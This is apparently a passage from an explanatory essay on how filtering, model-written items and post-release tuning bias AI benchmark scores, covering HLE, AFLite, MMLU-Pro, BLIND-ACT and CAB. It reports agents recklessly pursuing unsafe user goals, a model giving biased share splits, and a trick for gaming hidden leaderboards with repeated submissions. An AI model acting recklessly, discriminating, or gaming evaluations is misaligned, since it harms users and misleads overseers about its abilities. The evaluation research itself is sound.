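| HLE's organisers | Some biology, chemistry and health questions | Several experts reviewed it and disagreement remained | About 18% |
| FutureHouse | 321 chemistry and biology questions without images | Published evidence conflicted with the answer | 29% |
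| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 multi-step physics questions without images | The official answer was wrong or unphysical | 16% |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 physics questions without images, of which they reviewed 98 | The answer was wrong, or the question was ambiguous or lacked an assumption | At least 43% |

The physics figures differ partly because Ansari and colleagues counted unclear questions as well as wrong answers. The 104 questions they didn't review could also contain faults, so 43% is a minimum by their standard. Other specialists might set a different standard, because physicists often leave conventions unstated and an auditor has to decide whether a competent reader could have worked out what the author meant.

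Probably about 15 to 20% of HLE's official answers are wrong or seriously disputed, and many more questions are unclear. That is close to the 21% in the example, but it doesn't prove that writing questions against models caused the problem.

### Did the model check cause the errors?

Ansari and colleagues also audited five other physics benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison. In samples of 100 questions from each of three benchmarks built mainly from exercises and exams, they found 13, 18 and 26 questions with faulty materials, again looking only at questions GPT-5.6-Sol always failed. HLE's rate of 43% is much higher, but generations of students may have found the mistakes in textbook exercises, while few people have read an original research-level question. Experts wrote the other two benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, from scratch, and the auditors found faults in 38% and 60% of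 the questions they examined, so HLE's rate is not unusual for new, difficult questions.

*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, provides more direct evidence. It tested 21 models and selected the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly. Seventeen groups with expert knowledge reviewed all 40 in one shuffled list. They recommended revising or removing 16 of the hardest questions but only 5 of the easiest.

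This review avoids the one-sided checking that affected several of the repairs described earlier, and it shows that faulty questions are more common among those that models fail. An author who keeps only the questions that models fail will therefore keep a large share of the faulty ones. But difficult questions may also be harder to write correctly, which would produce some of the same pattern even if no models were involved.

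HLE's organisers could settle much of this by auditing a sample of the drafts that models answered correctly. If almost all of those drafts were sound, the original authors made few mistakes and the check concentrated them in the questions that passed. If many were unclear, or had wrong official answers that the model also gave, more of the errors would be due to the authors or the subject matter.

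### How much the errors changed the scores

Zhai and colleagues tried to repair the whole exam. Outside experts reviewed the question, answer and reference solution for each of the 2,500 items, and several models made eight attempts at each to reveal disagreements with the official answer. Alibaba's own experts then made the final decisions, accepting 668 items unchanged, revising 1,143 and labelling the other 689 uncertain. Not all 1,143 revised questions had been unusable, because some revisions changed only the reference solution, which doesn't affect a model's score.

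They then ran models on the original and corrected versions, using only questions without images:

| Model | Original HLE | Corrected HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points, and the order stayed the same except that a tie was broken. HLE's errors therefore lowered the scores but hardly changed the ranking, because a wrong answer key takes points from every model that answers correctly. Better models lose more points this way, which narrows their measured lead over weaker ones, but here the gaps changed little.

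Using models to find disagreements could have pushed the corrections towards answers that models tend to give. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained slightly less than average from the corrections, so they show no sign of having favoured it.

The errors also made models look more overconfident than they were. Models taking HLE state their confidence in each answer, and its organisers reported that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. But a model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the items whose question or answer Zhai and colleagues revised. It fell from 45 to 36 over all the questions, so some of the overconfidence was real.

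In physics, the corrections by Ansari and colleagues had a much larger effect. They deleted 86 questions that specialists had judged faulty, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of that rise follows from how they chose what to review. Deleting 86 questions that a model always fails from a set of 202 would raise its score from 47.3% to 82%, even if nothing was wrong with the questions. The actual score was a little lower, probably because the model had passed a few of the deleted questions in a separate set of runs. The result is convincing only if the specialists were right that the questions were faulty. They also didn't look for wrong answer keys that the model had matched.

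They also looked only at GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, which could favour it over other models. Its lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3 after the corrections. With 116 questions left, 3 points is only three or four questions, so this could be chance.

The corrected benchmark still contains some good hard questions, including one of the kind that writing against a model is supposed to find. In it, a projectile explodes in flight, and in all four attempts GPT-5.6-Sol used a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to work out where they land. The rule applies to positions at a single moment, but the fragments can hit the ground at different times.

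HLE's organisers removed errors that readers reported after the release and planned HLE-Rolling, a version they would update regularly with corrections and new questions. The new questions will need better checking than the originals if authors write them against stronger models.

### When a model writes the questions

Developers increasingly have models write benchmarks. An organiser can hide other models' attempts from the model writing the questions, but not the writer's own abilities. The writer may phrase questions in ways that suit it, as the Claude model that wrote many of the SWAA tasks may have done. The writer may also choose topics it knows and supply the official answers.

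If the model supplies the answer keys, wrong keys have the opposite effect from the one in HLE. Suppose that 5% of its keys are wrong because of its own misconceptions. It will probably repeat those mistakes when it takes the test and score full marks on those questions, while an equally good rival loses up to 5 points. If only the questions that the rival fails are then kept, and the rival solves 80% of the sound ones, the earlier calculation shows that 21% of the remaining questions will reward the model's mistakes. Models from the same line may share those misconceptions and benefit too.

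In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can build benchmarks with full access to other models' results. They asked five models to make a cheap substitute for an expensive coding benchmark. Each builder had 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a program to score them. It could read the scores and transcripts of seven "visible" models on the original benchmark and run those models on its drafts as often as it liked. The substitute was meant to rank models in the same order as the original, so the builder had no reason to make them all fail.

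The builders could not see the results of three held-out models or run those models on their drafts. Afterwards, the researchers collected new answers from all ten models and counted how often the new benchmark ranked a pair of models in the same order as the original did. Random ordering would match the original on about 50% of pairs.

The builders did little better than that. Across five builders and two original benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, they correctly ordered an average of 56% of the pairs of visible models and 51% of the pairs that included a held-out model. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench Verified, which ordered 70% of the visible pairs correctly but only 14% of the pairs with a held-out model. This looks like severe overfitting to the visible models, though one or two badly placed models could account for much of the gap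 because each model appears in nine pairs.

A benchmark can fit the visible models by luck. Another builder, GLM-5.2, tried seven ways of weighting its scoring rules and reached 75% agreement on the visible pairs. When the researchers collected new answers from the same seven models, its final benchmark agreed on only 55%. Choosing the best of several ways of scoring can inflate the result, just as choosing the best of 20 prompts can.

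The held-out models are not fully independent of the builders. Claude Opus 4.7 was both one of the five builders and one of the three held-out models. GPT-5.5 was held out, but GPT-5.4, from the same model line, was a builder. Hiding the held-out models' results from the builders guards against fitting the tasks to those results, but Claude could still write tasks that suit it.

Researchers can look for this kind of favour by comparing a model's lead over other models on its own benchmark with its lead on somebody else's. Suppose Claude scores 70% on the tasks it wrote, where other models average 50%, and 60% on GPT's tasks, where they average 48%. Claude's lead is 20 points on its own benchmark and 12 on GPT's, which suggests it favoured itself by 8 points. Comparing leads instead of raw scores avoids mistaking a model's strength, or a benchmark's easiness, for bias.

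With 50 tasks in each benchmark, however, the standard error of that difference would be 9 or 10 points, so an advantage of 8 points could easily be chance. Three of the five builders were also among the ten models tested, and each built two benchmarks, so the researchers could average six such comparisons. That would reduce the standard error to about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a large bias but not one of 3 or 4 points, often the difference between two leading models. A study of this size could therefore find no favouritism and still miss a bias big enough to change which model comes first.

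## Filtering finished items by model results

Even when authors write every item without seeing a model attempt it, the organisers can undo the blinding by running models on the finished items and discarding the ones the models solve. METR avoided this with SWAA by choosing which tasks to drop based only on human failures. Many other organisers do filter on model results, because it is an easy way to make a benchmark harder.

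### How chance lowers a filtered score

Suppose blinded authors write 100 items. A model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easy items and a 30% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones, so it should score about 60%. The organisers run it once and keep only the items it fails. On average, they keep 5 easy items and 35 hard ones.

The model's score on these 40 items is zero because the organisers chose items it had failed. If they run it again, it should solve 5 × 0.9 + 35 × 0.3 = 15 of them, or 37.5%, even though the model hasn't improved. Some of its first failures were bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat on all the same items. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

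The second score is still well below 60%, because nearly 90% of the remaining items are hard ones. How other models do depends on whether they find the same items hard:

| Model | All 100 items | The 40 kept items |
|---|---|---|
| The filtering model, on the attempt used for filtering | 60% | 0% |
| The filtering model, on a new attempt | 60% | 37.5% |
| A model that finds the same items hard | 60% | 37.5% |
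| An equally good model with unrelated weaknesses | 60% | 60% |

A new attempt removes the bad luck, but the ranking is still unfair. The last model leads the first by 22.5 points, even though the two are equally good.

Running the model more times before filtering reduces the effect of luck. If the organisers keep only items that the model fails twice, about 25 remain, almost all of them hard, and the model scores 31% on a third attempt. But the model with unrelated weaknesses still scores 60%, so its undeserved lead grows to 29 points.

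*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the coding benchmark that OpenAI stopped recommending, shows how much a filter can magnify the gap between two models. The strongest models solve about 99% of its 642 tasks. It therefore adds a Hard split of 51 tasks, based on model failures and another round of expert audits. OpenAI's Astra solves 46 of these and Google's Gemini solves 30, although the two are tied on the other 591 tasks.

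Moving the tasks that models fail into the Hard split helps explain the tie, because it leaves few failures elsewhere. Astra's lead of 16 tasks is 2.5 points on the full benchmark and 31 points on the Hard split. If the makers used the same runs to select the tasks and score the models, Gemini would probably pass some of the 21 Hard tasks it failed on a rerun. The 50-minute time limit may also explain some of these failures, since 13 of Gemini's runs on the full benchmark reached the limit and failed.

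### Filtering against one model with AFLite

*WinoGrande* (2019), a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, introduced AFLite, an algorithm that filters a dataset to remove accidental cues that give away the answer. For example, if the people who write contradictions tend to use the word "not", a model can spot contradictions without understanding them.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train the adversary model on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part. The makers of WinoGrande trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of about 53,000 items.
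2. Use the adversary to convert every remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text.
3. Split the items at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on the embeddings in one part, and have it predict the answers in the other. Do this many times with different splits.
4. Calculate how often the classifiers predicted each item correctly. An item that they got right in 18 of 20 attempts has a predictability score of 0.9.
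5. Drop the items with the highest scores, as long as those scores are above a set threshold. Then return to step 3 with the remaining items, and stop when few items qualify for removal.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) argues that AFLite can remove items with cues that nobody has noticed, which is an advantage over searching for known cues. But an item can also be predictable because the adversary model can do the task without such cues, and AFLite treats both kinds of item the same way.

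Phang and colleagues tested how this filtering affects a benchmark by applying AFLite to four language datasets, with each of 18 models as the adversary, and scoring all 18 models on the remaining items. They changed the algorithm so that the classifiers learned only from training items and the test items did not influence the filter. For most adversaries, the first round removed more than half the test items.

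Filtering with stronger adversaries generally left harder items. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary got stronger, which further narrowed the spread of scores.

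The ranking of the models changed with the adversary. It changed most on MNLI and SNLI, a similar dataset, where the strongest filters left all the models between 35 and 45%. If 500 items remained, the difference between two models' scores would have a standard error of about 3 points, so chance alone could reorder much of a list of 18 models in that range. On the two datasets of common-sense questions, scores stayed further above guessing and the better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the adversary.

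Chance doesn't explain why models ranked lower on items filtered against them. Nearly every model fell several places when Phang and colleagues filtered the items against its own base model, and none rose. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. The researchers trained the versions they scored separately from the versions they used for filtering, so the drops weren't due to one unlucky training run. RoBERTa-large had the same kind of disadvantage on ANLI.

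The filter also favoured items that people disagree about. Five workers had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and an item needed at least three matching labels to be accepted. Phang and colleagues found that workers had agreed less on the surviving items when the adversary was stronger. Some of these items may be hard but fair, while others may be ambiguous or have the wrong label. When the workers split three to two, a model that gives the minority's label is marked wrong, and a strict filter makes more of the final score depend on such cases. Questions with wrong answer keys became more common in Humanity's Last Exam for a similar reason.

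### Why a panel member can't gain from its own vote

Newer benchmarks often filter items with a panel of models instead of a single adversary. BigCodeBench-Hard contains 148 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, and one condition for including a task was that fewer than half of the models in a panel had solved it. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, started with 2,200 computer-generated questions. Its makers ran four models on them and sent human reviewers the 1,013 questions that at most two models got right.

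Using several models spreads the influence among them, but each panel member still affects the items on which it will later be scored. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, worked out that a member's own vote can never raise its score if the organisers score the same answers that they used for filtering.

Suppose a panel has four models and the organisers keep an item if fewer than half of them (at most one) solve it. If at least two of the first three models solve an item, the organisers drop it whatever the fourth does. If none of the three solves it, they keep it. The fourth model's result matters only when exactly one of the others solves the item. In that case, the organisers drop the item if the fourth model solves it and keep it if the fourth model fails. The fourth model therefore fails every item that its own result keeps in the benchmark.

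Suppose the other three votes are enough to keep 40 items, of which the fourth member solves 10. Another 32 items depend on the fourth member's vote, and that member solves 16 of them. The organisers drop those 16 and keep the 16 it fails, so it scores 10 out of 56, or 18%.

Now suppose an unrelated model of equal skill takes the fourth seat. It also solves 16 of the 32 items, so the organisers again keep 16. The original member would be expected to solve 8 of those 16, because the organisers selected them using the other model's failures. It would then score 18 out of 56, or 32%. The difference of 14 points is its own-vote penalty.

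The general formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let s be the member's score when the outside model votes in its place. When the member votes instead, the benchmark loses l items, all of which the member solved, and gains e items, all of which it failed. If the benchmark then has n items, the member's score is lower by

(e × s + l × (1 − s)) / n

Nothing in this expression can be negative, so the penalty can't be either. In the example, the two models disagree on half of the 32 items, so e and l are both 8. That gives 8/56, the same 14 points.

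In a small panel, one model's answer can decide whether a question passes the filter. For 610 of the 1,013 ARCH-B questions sent to reviewers, exactly two of the four models had answered correctly. A correct answer from either of the other two would have kept the question from reaching reviewers.

### How large the penalty is

Li measured the penalty with stored results from earlier runs of 124 models on BigCodeBench and 75 on MMLU, so Li could draw thousands of hypothetical panels without running any models. In each comparison, Li replaced a panel member with an outside model and recorded how much the member's score rose. Li then subtracted the change from replacing a different member with the same outside model, which removes part of the effect of simply changing the panel.

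With an eight-member panel, the penalty was 4.07 points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU. Either is large enough to change the order of two closely matched models. The penalty fell to 0.39 points on BigCodeBench with 96 members and to 1.03 points on MMLU with 64.

A larger panel helps because each member's vote decides a smaller share of the items. If every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally common among the items, the number of other members who solve an item is equally likely to be anything from none to all of them. With eight members, there are eight possible counts for the other seven, and only one of these makes the last vote decisive, so a given member's vote decides one item in eight. With 96 members, it decides one in 96. The penalty on BigCodeBench shrank roughly in proportion to the panel's size, but on MMLU it shrank more slowly.

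Testing the models again on reworded tasks removed most of the penalty. BigCodeBench has two versions of each task, one with a detailed description of the code and one with a shorter instruction in ordinary language. When a panel of eight models voted with its answers to the detailed version, its members lost 4.05 points on that version and 1.24 on the other. The second loss was always about a third of the first, across panel sizes from 4 to 64 and with the versions swapped. So roughly two-thirds of the penalty came from the particular answers used as votes, and the rest came from weaknesses the models showed in both versions. Both versions share the same underlying tasks, so the remaining third might be smaller on new tasks.

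A model can also lose points because other models from its line were on the panel. Li compared eight-model panels that had four models from one line with panels that had only one, replacing the other three with models of similar skill. Models from that line that had never been on a panel scored 0.66 points lower on items chosen using the panels with four, relative to similar models from lines the change didn't affect. The effect is small, as Li says, but it appeared clearly in six of the seven lines tested. Most readers would never suspect it, because the affected models aren't in any list of panel members.

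A larger panel doesn't necessarily solve this problem. As panels grew, the penalty from a model's own vote shrank, but the extra penalty from other panel members in its line did not, because larger random panels contained more of them. On MMLU, this extra penalty stayed between 0.25 and 1.26 points at every panel size.

### What happened to the rankings in MMLU-Pro

To make MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran eight small models on the original questions and removed the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. Half of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 2, two were versions of Yi, and the others were Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

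The organisers then added new questions, increased the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, and had experts check the results. The new benchmark separated strong models much better than the old one. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 1 point on MMLU and by 9 on MMLU-Pro. The filter was only one of several changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to it alone. Wang and colleagues also list scores for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which were used in the filter, next to those of models that were not.

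Li looked for effects of the filter in the 6,580 original MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro. Stored MMLU results were available for five of the eight models used for filtering. Compared with similar models not used for filtering, these five scored 1.68 points lower on the kept questions than their overall scores would predict. The shortfall was 5.36 points for Llama-2-13B and 2.02 for Llama-2-7B, but Yi-6B scored about a point higher than expected. The stored results came from different runs than the ones used for filtering, so Yi-6B's result doesn't contradict the formula.

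Li then checked whether filtering changed the models' ranking. Li counted a reversal only if one system was clearly ahead of another on the full set of questions and clearly behind it on the surviving ones, after allowing for the large number of comparisons. Li found no reversals among the five panel models and 70 systems unrelated to them. Adding 79 systems that other developers had built from the panel's models produced 36 reversals, and in each one the system that fell behind was derived from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B.

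Llama's votes may well have hurt its descendants, but Li doesn't claim that they did, because the panel's original votes aren't available and the published benchmark doesn't show whether the filter or the later expert review removed a question. Also, if the filter started from the same 14,042 questions that Li used, about a fifth of the missing ones disappeared for some other reason.

The surviving questions are also so hard that many weaker systems scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Among the panel members and the unrelated systems, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random selections of the same size. Most of these changes involved systems scoring near 25%. Among systems that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is no more than random selection would produce.

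Difficulty doesn't seem to explain everything. Li also compared the questions that MMLU-Pro kept with random sets that had similar subjects, estimated difficulty and answer letters. Of the 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7B descendant and an unrelated system, 315 changed order on the kept questions, compared with 34 to 44 on the random sets. The random sets were still slightly easier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, but the pattern is what one would expect if the Llama models' correct answers had caused the filter to remove many of the questions that related models also answered well.

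The result for BigCodeBench-Hard is more reassuring. The order of 935 out of 11,628 pairs of models differed between the 148 hard tasks and the full benchmark, but random sets of 148 tasks changed the order of 615 to 975 pairs. Li could not establish any reversal, so two models swapping places on the Hard set is not good evidence that the panel caused the change.

### A filter that worked for only one model

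Organisers sometimes filter items to remove a specific defect, rather than just to make the benchmark harder. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. The defect was that a model could often pick the right answer from the four options without seeing the question.

One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Civil Code might recognise the first phrase as real law without seeing the question.

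Ovcharov showed each set of options to Claude Haiku 4.5 eight times, in random order and without the question. Haiku chose the correct answer 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It got 1,419 sets right in all eight attempts, when guessing would produce less than one. Ovcharov dropped every question that Haiku got right at least five times, along with a few that had too many unreadable replies, and kept 8,128.

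On the remaining questions, Haiku scored 0.204 from the options alone, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Its score no longer showed the defect, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a held-out model, still scored 0.515.

Some models score above 0.25 because they favour one letter. Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 92% of the questions and scored 0.292, because A was the correct answer 29% of the time. Ovcharov therefore calculated the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone, and subtracted that from its actual score.

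| Model | Score from the options alone | Expected from letter habits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.493 | 0.253 | +0.240 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | 0.244 | +0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the filtering model | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 |

The filter found faulty questions. On a sample of those it rejected, 11 of 12 other models scored between 0.518 and 0.789 when shown only the answer options. Judging by the rejected and accepted questions together, GPT-5.6 would probably have scored about 0.60 on the whole exam before filtering. Removing a third of the questions therefore lowered its score by about 9 points, compared with 18 for Haiku.

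The filter generally lowered scores more for models that more often chose the same options as Haiku. This is probably because Haiku prefers a wrong option on the remaining questions, and similar models prefer it too. The relationship is based on 11 models and is only moderate without Llama 3.1 8B, so it is weaker evidence than the scores themselves.

GPT-5.6 might have memorised the exam, which had been public since July 2024. Ovcharov tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for memorisation by asking them to supply a missing wrong option, since an examiner's invented wording can't be worked out from the law. Gemini reproduced the option almost exactly in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 did so in 6.4%. In those cases, the models were no better at picking the right answer without seeing the question, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain their scores.

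Changing the question format worked better than filtering. In the multiple-choice part of LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the options are phrases such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.228, slightly below guessing. An author can write options this way without running a model. Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with correct answers from other questions, but Sonnet's score then fell to 0.168. That is no better, because a model could exploit it by avoiding the options that look right.

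### Filtering for the fault that a benchmark measures

When a benchmark measures how often models do something wrong, the filter usually keeps the items on which models misbehave. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines et al., 2025) presents BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks for AI agents that operate a desktop computer. It measures "blind goal-directedness", or pursuing a user's goal even when it is unsafe, contradictory or impossible. In one task, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

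Shayegani and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand, tried them on several agents, and dropped those that "did not reliably elicit" the behaviour or that proved uninteresting. They then tested nine models and found the behaviour in 80.8% of cases on average.

Such a filter can raise the measured fault rate without the agents becoming more reckless. Suppose authors write 300 tasks. Agents show the fault 20% of the time on 200 of them and 80% of the time on the other 100, for an average of 40%. If the authors keep only the tasks that produce the fault in a trial run, they keep 40 of the first group and 80 of the second. New runs on those 120 tasks will show the fault 60% of the time. If the authors keep only the tasks that produce the fault in both of two trial runs, the rate rises to 73%.

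The 80.8% is therefore good evidence that these models often behave this way on tasks that encourage it. It doesn't measure how often they would do so in ordinary use, or even on the full set of tasks the authors first thought of. Shayegani and colleagues could estimate the rate for the full set by running the same nine models on the tasks they dropped.

Filtering biases comparisons between models less, but it can still affect them. The rates ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1, and a filter is unlikely to create a gap that wide. But a model whose results were used to choose the tasks would tend to look worse than an equally careful model whose results weren't, for the same reason that a model on the filtering panel scores lower on an ordinary benchmark.

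The filter could also exaggerate the benefit of a remedy. When Shayegani and colleagues told the agents to pause and reflect before each step, the average rate fell to 61.4%. If they had chosen the tasks by running agents with the standard prompt, some tasks may have been included because of a quirk of that prompt, and agents would do better on those with any new prompt. This effect is probably too small to explain GPT-4.1's fall from 84.4% to 44.4%, but it could explain a drop of a few points.

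Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) go further in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, using a program to search for questions that elicit biased answers. A model writes questions that mention a user's sex, race or religion, and a target model answers versions that differ only in that detail. Another model judges how biased the answers are. The program then rewrites the questions to get more biased answers, and human checkers approve the highest-scoring questions for a benchmark called CAB.

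This is a sensible way to discover where models treat people differently. In response to one question, about how a company's founders should divide its shares, Grok 4 wrote an email proposing 40% for a male founder but an equal share of 33% for a female one. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found little bias in average conversations and more in particular areas, so they search for those areas. A high bias score on CAB doesn't contradict that research, because CAB leaves out the questions that models answered fairly.

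Staab and colleagues also collect three answers to each version of a question. With only one, the program would keep many questions because of a single odd answer. But repeated answers don't remove the advantage of a model that was never a target. Staab and colleagues rank GPT-5 as the least biased model, and they used GPT-5 mini, from the same line, to write and judge the questions. In a study with 47 people, the judge's scores matched human opinions well. That makes favouritism in the judging less likely, but it doesn't test whether the questions themselves suit GPT-5.

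### Ways to limit the damage

Li's results show that enlarging the panel greatly reduces the own-vote penalty, but it doesn't make the remaining items representative of those the authors wrote. It also won't stop filters from favouring questions that people disagree about, because Phang and colleagues found this effect with every adversary they used.

The panel should also draw on many model families. *ProactiveBench* (2026), which tests proactive behaviour in models that handle images, used 22 models from 10 families. It dropped an item if at least six models could answer it in the first turn, when they were not supposed to have enough information. The paper argues that this filter won't affect future models because they will all face the same data, but equally good models can still get different scores on the same items if the filter matches the weaknesses of one of them. With so many families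 on the panel, though, no single one is likely to have much influence on the filter.

Li found that drawing the panel from more model lines reduced the disadvantage of the line that had dominated it, but did not test whether the new rankings were more accurate. Ovcharov recommends filtering with models from several companies and accepting that fewer questions will remain. This should work better than using Haiku alone, but a varied panel of weak models could still miss a defect that a stronger model would exploit.

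Organisers can avoid the own-vote penalty by leaving the panel's models out of the results. They should also leave out closely related models, or at least list them separately. But the newest models are usually the best for finding easy items, and they are also the ones readers most want to compare. Filtering with older models allows organisers to include the new ones in the results, but some items will then be too easy for them.

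The choice of items can still affect the order of nearly tied models. Li describes an experiment in which Zheng and Yang split models into two halves by owner, used one half to choose items that worked similarly across model families, and scored the other half on those items. The overall ranking hardly changed, but nearly tied models from different families swapped places more often than they did on comparable random selections of items.

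If organisers want to include the panel's models, they should publish every vote, the members' names and the rule for ties. Anyone could then score each member on the items that the other members' votes would have selected, just as organisers can do with human testers. Researchers can't do this for MMLU-Pro because the votes aren't available. Ovcharov published the questions that survived but didn't save how often Haiku answered each one correctly, so nobody can try a stricter or looser threshold without running Haiku again.

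Organisers can go further by keeping a random sample of the items that the filter would remove. In the first example in this section, the model failed 40 items and solved 60. The organisers could keep 10 of the 60 at random and count each one six times. On a new attempt, the model would solve on average 37.5% of the 40 failed items. It would solve 75% of the sampled items, because some of its earlier successes were lucky. The expected weighted score is 0.4 × 37.5% + 0.6 × 75% = 60%, the same as on the full set.

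With 10 items in the sample, that score would have a standard error of about 9 points, but with ten times as many items of both kinds, it would be under 3. The organisers would still run only half as many items, and they could report the score on the hard items separately. The weighting also works for a model that had no part in the filtering, whatever its weaknesses, because every item the authors wrote had a known chance of being included.

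## Training and tuning on a benchmark after its release

Blinding controls only what authors know while they write the benchmark. Model developers can study it for years after its release, and they have good reason to, because customers and investors read the scores.

Developers can overfit a model to a benchmark in several ways. They may train it on leaked items, often by accident, or on similar tasks, such as a thousand payroll scripts with faulty clock rules. They may also make several versions of the model and release the one that scores highest on the benchmark.

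### What overfitting looks like in the scores

The table uses invented figures to show how each kind of overfitting might change a model's scores. Without overfitting, the model would score 60% on the benchmark's 500 public items, on private items by the same authors, on new items of the same type, and on the other kinds of work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

| What the developer does | Public items | Private items | New items of the same type | Other kinds of work |
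|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Trains on the public items | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Trains on many similar tasks | 75% | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Releases the best of 20 equally good versions, judged on the public items | 64% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Training on leaked items creates a large gap between a model's scores on public and private items, and the model may also be able to recite the questions. Choosing whichever of 20 versions scores highest on the public items creates a much smaller gap, because that score is partly luck. With 500 private items, the gap's standard error would be about 3 points, so a 4-point gap in a single model could be due to chance.

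Training a model on tasks similar to a benchmark's raises its scores on old and new items alike, so a new test of the same type can't detect it. It is also hard to call this cheating, because the model really has become better at that type of task, such as writing payroll scripts. The score misleads only readers who take it as evidence of how well the model does other kinds of work.

### Learning from scores alone

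Keeping the items private doesn't fully protect a benchmark if developers can submit as many models as they like and see every score. If a developer submits 100 sets of random answers to 500 hidden yes-or-no questions, the best set will score about 56%. The developer can then raise the score to about 64%, without knowing anything about the subject, by reversing the answers in every set that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote on each question.

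*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that makes it harder to overfit to the test set through repeated submissions. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the same team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Most random submissions therefore receive the same score, so the developer can't tell which ones did slightly better by chance.

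Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a related method in *The reusable holdout*. An analyst submits a question about the data, and a program compares the answer on the training data with the answer on a hidden set. If the two roughly agree, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ too much, it returns the hidden answer with random noise added.

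Both methods need an organiser who controls the scores. Once the items and answers are public, developers can calculate exact scores themselves as often as they want.

### Rebuilding old tests

Researchers can look for overfitting by writing a new version of an old test and comparing the scores. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that vision researchers had used for years to compare models. The team collected new test photographs by following the original procedure as closely as possible, and models scored 11 to 14 points lower on them than on the original ones.

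Years of choosing models by their ImageNet scores probably didn't cause this drop. The models kept almost the same ranking, and those with the highest original scores tended to lose the least, whereas overfitting should have hurt the newest and most heavily tuned models most. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to noise in how the team had matched the difficulty of old and new photographs, leaving less than 4 percentage points unexplained.

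Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied repeated testing more directly in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly on one part of the test data, but the organisers chose the winner using another part, which they used only once. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

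The Kaggle study is reassuring about choosing models by test score, but Kaggle entrants normally couldn't train on the test answers, whereas language models can sometimes be trained on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) therefore had people write GSM1k, about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems designed to match GSM8K, a popular public benchmark.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites the study's finding that accuracy fell by up to 13 points on the new problems, and that Phi and Mistral models overfit at nearly every size. In a later version of the study, the largest drop was 8 points. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact wording of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that leaked problems were partly responsible. The leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting.

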